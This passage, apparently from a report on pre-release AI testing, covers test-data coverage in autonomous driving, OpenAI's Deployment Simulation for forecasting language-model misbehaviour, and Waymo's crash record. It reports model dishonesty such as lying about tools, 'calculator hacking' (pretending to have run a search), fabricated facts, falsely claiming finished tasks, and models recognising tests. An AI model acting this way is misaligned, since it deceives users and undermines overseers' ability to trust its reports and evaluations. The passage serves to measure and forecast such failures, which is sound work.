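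Checking only whether a test set contains each pattern can hide how rarely some patterns appear. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared scenes from the CARLA driving simulator with Argoverse, a collection of real driving data. One pattern, in which four road users interact at a junction and one pulls out from behind another, appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. A simple checklist would list it as present in both, but 1,000 simulated scenes would contain only about three examples, far too few to estimate how often a car mishandles the pattern.

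### What standards and official guidance require

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into known and unknown, and test data must provide evidence about both. According to Sahu and Carlan, the standard requires training and test datasets to approximate the real world well, but it gives no practical guidance on how to collect them.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends more specifically that test data cover the whole intended mission and carry labels for every feature that matters to it. The data should also be representative in how often situations occur and which ones occur together, which a count of pairs does not check. Synthetic data should be equivalent to real data in operation. As one check, the guidebook suggests running principal component analysis on the real and synthetic data separately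 to see whether the main patterns of variation agree. Developers should also supply a data card that records the data's origin, alterations and limitations.

The guidebook also recommends separate held-out sets for independent testers. Developers commonly reserve 10 to 30% of the original dataset for testing, but a random sample won't include conditions that are missing from the full dataset, such as snow.

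The National Academies recommend addressing this problem by having a separate team write its own data requirements and collect its own test data. Several teams can also write requirements independently, and good agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are sound. A second team might have thought of fog, but teams with the same background could all forget the same condition.

The Academies also propose a catalogue that divides the domain into scenarios, with an error rate for each and stricter limits where errors would cause more harm. A single average would no longer decide whether a component passes, and in the fog example, the 30% would be reported separately instead of being averaged into the 2.28%. Testers should also alter backgrounds and other irrelevant details to find out whether the model relies on them. One model that distinguished bears from dogs had learned to use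 snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A test set in which every bear stood in snow would not have revealed this, even if it included every animal and every kind of weather. Counting the combinations of animal and weather would have shown that bears without snow were missing.

None of these documents specifies how many images or how much coverage is enough. The defence guidebook notes that, when it was published, no official guidance explained how to meet the department's rules on approving data. The Academies conclude that developers cannot fully answer this question before release, because they cannot yet check whether their data vary in all the ways that will matter in use.

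## Pre-release tests compared with what happened in use

After release, a developer can check how well its tests matched real use. OpenAI did this for its language models in 2026 by forecasting how often each kind of bad reply would occur and then counting the bad replies. Waymo's crash record shows how its cars performed over 271.3 million miles after passing the company's tests, but there is no matching forecast to compare it with.

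### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation. It tests a new model on conversations that people had with an older one:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
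2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another language model grade each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used plain Monte Carlo, with the mix of requests taken from real use. It drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, the model in the main test, and about 200,000 were with each of its three predecessors. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary chat.

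The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate speech, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty. In "calculator hacking", for example, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table shows six of these new forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

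| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast error across all the releases studied was a factor of 1.5. The forecast for lying about tools was within 5% of the actual rate, which had tripled since the previous model, but the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

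### Comparison with simpler forecasts

OpenAI already tests new models on deliberately difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Across three releases, the rate of one type of harmful content or another in actual use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the tests on difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

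Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts involved extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer about extremism in the difficult-prompt test, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine out of ten comparisons and the difficult prompts in seven. A developer cannot know before release which rates will change by a large factor. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

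A forecaster could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the other 9.

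The average score depends mainly on three behaviours. The simulation did much worse than assuming no change on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. Its gains and losses in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. One release is therefore too little evidence to say which method is better on average. But assuming no change can never predict an increase, whereas the simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple.

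Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 10 safe replies in every 100,000, the forecast and the "actual" rate will both be about 10 per 100,000 too high, and the two can still match. Graders also need to read the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly.

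### Changed traffic and an unrealistic simulation

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Let $r(\text{new})$ be the new model's rate in real use, $r(\text{new}\to\text{new})$ its rate when it replays its own conversations, and $r(\text{new}\to\text{old})$ its rate when it replays the older model's, which is the forecast. Then

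$$\frac{r(\text{new})}{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})} = \frac{r(\text{new})}{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}\times\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}.$$

The first factor on the right measures the error from the simulation, and the second measures the error from changed traffic. These errors can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 10, the replay of new conversations gives 4, and the replay of old ones gives 5. The factors are then 10/4 = 2.5 and 4/5 = 0.8, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of only 2.

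For GPT-5.4, the largest error from changed traffic was a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service. They have since corrected the software.

Tool use is harder to test because the result of editing a file or sending a network request depends on the state of other systems at that moment. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network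 services.

They then asked a third model to pick the real session from a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would mean guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and this judge against each other, so a different judge might notice differences that this one missed. Rates of misbehaviour in the simulated sessions were also similar to those in the real ones, but only for GPT-5.4, the model that had produced the original sessions, so that comparison doesn't test a forecast for a new agent.

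The timing of the sample matters too. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations would probably reduce the error from changed traffic.

### Models that recognise a test

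A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of transcripts from conventional tests. It seems to have recognized most of the conventional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

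The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was undergoing an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations (about 54 cases), 0.007% of simulated ones (about 21 cases) and 26.8% of tests for scheming. The gap between the first two figures is too large to be chance, so the simulation differed slightly from real use, but it was much closer to real use than the scheming tests were.

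### The smallest rate the simulation can measure

OpenAI says its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If that rate applied to all the 2.5 billion daily ChatGPT messages that Liu and colleagues cite, the behaviour would occur 12,500 times a day.

New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to find because no grader exists for them yet. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and they ran the audit after they knew about that behaviour.

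For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that any new misbehaviour occurred in at most about 0.003% of replies. This limit assumes that the audit finds every behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample. A behaviour at the limit would produce about 20 examples on average, and fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time.

### A repeat with public conversations

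Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the company also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors shared their chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 WildChat conversations and 1.75 with recent private ones. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

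*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. When given conversations from WildChat, a public chat dataset, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use, although the behaviour did not exist when people wrote those conversations. An outsider would have to grade responses without seeing the models' written reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

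For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents and tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with an average factor of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour, so the two figures probably use different kinds of average. Poor results for agents are unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

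Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll took replies from 15 models made by four companies and had an OpenAI model judge them. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Anthropic's automated auditing tool, Petri, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Petri uses invented conversations designed to provoke serious misalignment, so the agreement may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour. It may also mean that common, minor faults determine both rankings. Sheahan and Carroll say they do not know which is right.

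### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The data cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of June 2026. The comparison excludes freeways and counts crashes regardless of fault. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo published.

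| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

The 95% reduction is the least certain because it is based on about three crashes. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%.

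The human benchmark starts from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo then weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the benchmark is $0.75\times6 + 0.25\times2 = 5$ crashes per million miles. If human drivers do only a quarter of their driving downtown, the unweighted city average is 3, which would be too strict a benchmark for Waymo.

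The weighting does not account for the time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. Human drivers fail to report many crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises its benchmark for crashes with any injury accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in these crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply the correction to its benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

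### An outside analysis

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, took another approach to unreported crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents that companies had reported to federal regulators by the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. The cars' crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and their injury-crash rate was 81% lower.

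The 81% reduction is very close to Waymo's own 82%, but the underlying rates differ. Teoh and colleagues give 1.49 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.28 for Waymo, while Waymo's own comparison gives 3.77 and 0.67. Teoh and colleagues' human rate covers whole urban areas and adds nothing for unreported crashes, and they left out Waymo crashes that they thought most people would not report. The two comparisons also cover different periods. Methods with such different assumptions could easily have disagreed, so their agreement is good evidence that the reduction in injuries is large.

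However, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a car that crashes less often than human drivers is not necessarily safe, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

On real streets, as in the Chandler simulation, Waymo's software does better at intersections than when another vehicle approaches from behind. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, while front-to-rear injury crashes are only 48% below it. The simulation therefore indicated which kind of crash would be hardest for the software to prevent, although it did not predict how often such crashes would happen.

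### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles from the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths.

*Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light, killing a person in one car and pushing that car into an empty Waymo. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and he struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. The Dallas death falls outside the cities and period that Waymo's comparison covers.

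Figures from Teoh and colleagues allow a rough comparison of fatal crashes. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a driver would be involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had about three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal. If all three were, a driver with the human rate would do at least as well by luck 15% of the time. If only one was, the chance would be about 2%. Waymo's streets may also be less deadly than average, since nearly half of its crashes in the study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. In that case, the expected number would be below six, and the evidence that Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes would be weaker.

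Small numbers also explain a public dispute in July 2026. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller rejects that conclusion and points out that the San Francisco crash is one of the three Waymo crashes it rests on. Without that crash, the ratio would be about 1. Removing it only from Waymo's side would be unfair, though, because the figures for human drivers also include crashes they did not cause. Even with it included, three crashes are compatible with a Waymo rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the ride-hail rate.

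In January, Zipper (2026) expressed scepticism in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. That scepticism is still justified for deaths, but it is harder to defend for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates.

### Early warning of severe failures

Deployment Simulation and Waymo's record, like any plain Monte Carlo estimate, measure common failures much more precisely than rare ones. The standard error is about 7% of the rate for Waymo's 183 injury crashes and about 58% for its three serious ones.

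Waymo also combines all its software versions in one record. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026. At the average rate, they would have about three injury crashes a week, but only one crash with serious injury or death every 22 weeks. If an update made serious crashes ten times as frequent, there would be a 41% chance of none in the first two weeks.

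Deployment Simulation can at least find common problems before release, but it too is likely to miss rare ones. A million replayed conversations have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest using a form of importance sampling to find such failures, but acknowledge that it would still miss those caused by a new ability that people had no reason to use in older conversations.

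A dangerous fault can also be common without showing up in the crash rate. In most of the cases behind its recalls, Waymo's software drove past stopped school buses or into closed freeway lanes without causing a collision, so the crash rate hardly reflected those faults. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data do not count untouched vehicles either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. On a city street, a similar crash would count only if another vehicle touched the Waymo.

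### Dependence on the developer's data

Waymo publishes its mileage by location and the identification numbers of its crash reports, so other researchers can repeat its calculations. But the company supplies both the crash reports and the mileage, including the data that Teoh and colleagues used. Regulators require the crash reports and can investigate inconsistencies, whereas no national rule requires companies to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes involving Cruise, a former competitor, that they thought might have been reported to the police, but they could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published suitable mileage figures.

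They recommend that regulators require mileage by month, location and type of operation, and standard descriptions of damage instead of vague phrases such as "sustained minor damage". Outsiders have even less data on language models, because developers keep the private conversations and the models' full reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll propose that companies help build public collections of recent conversations from consenting users, including long agent sessions, and check them against private data. An outside group could then make its own forecast before a release, though it would still need the developer to publish the actual rates afterwards.
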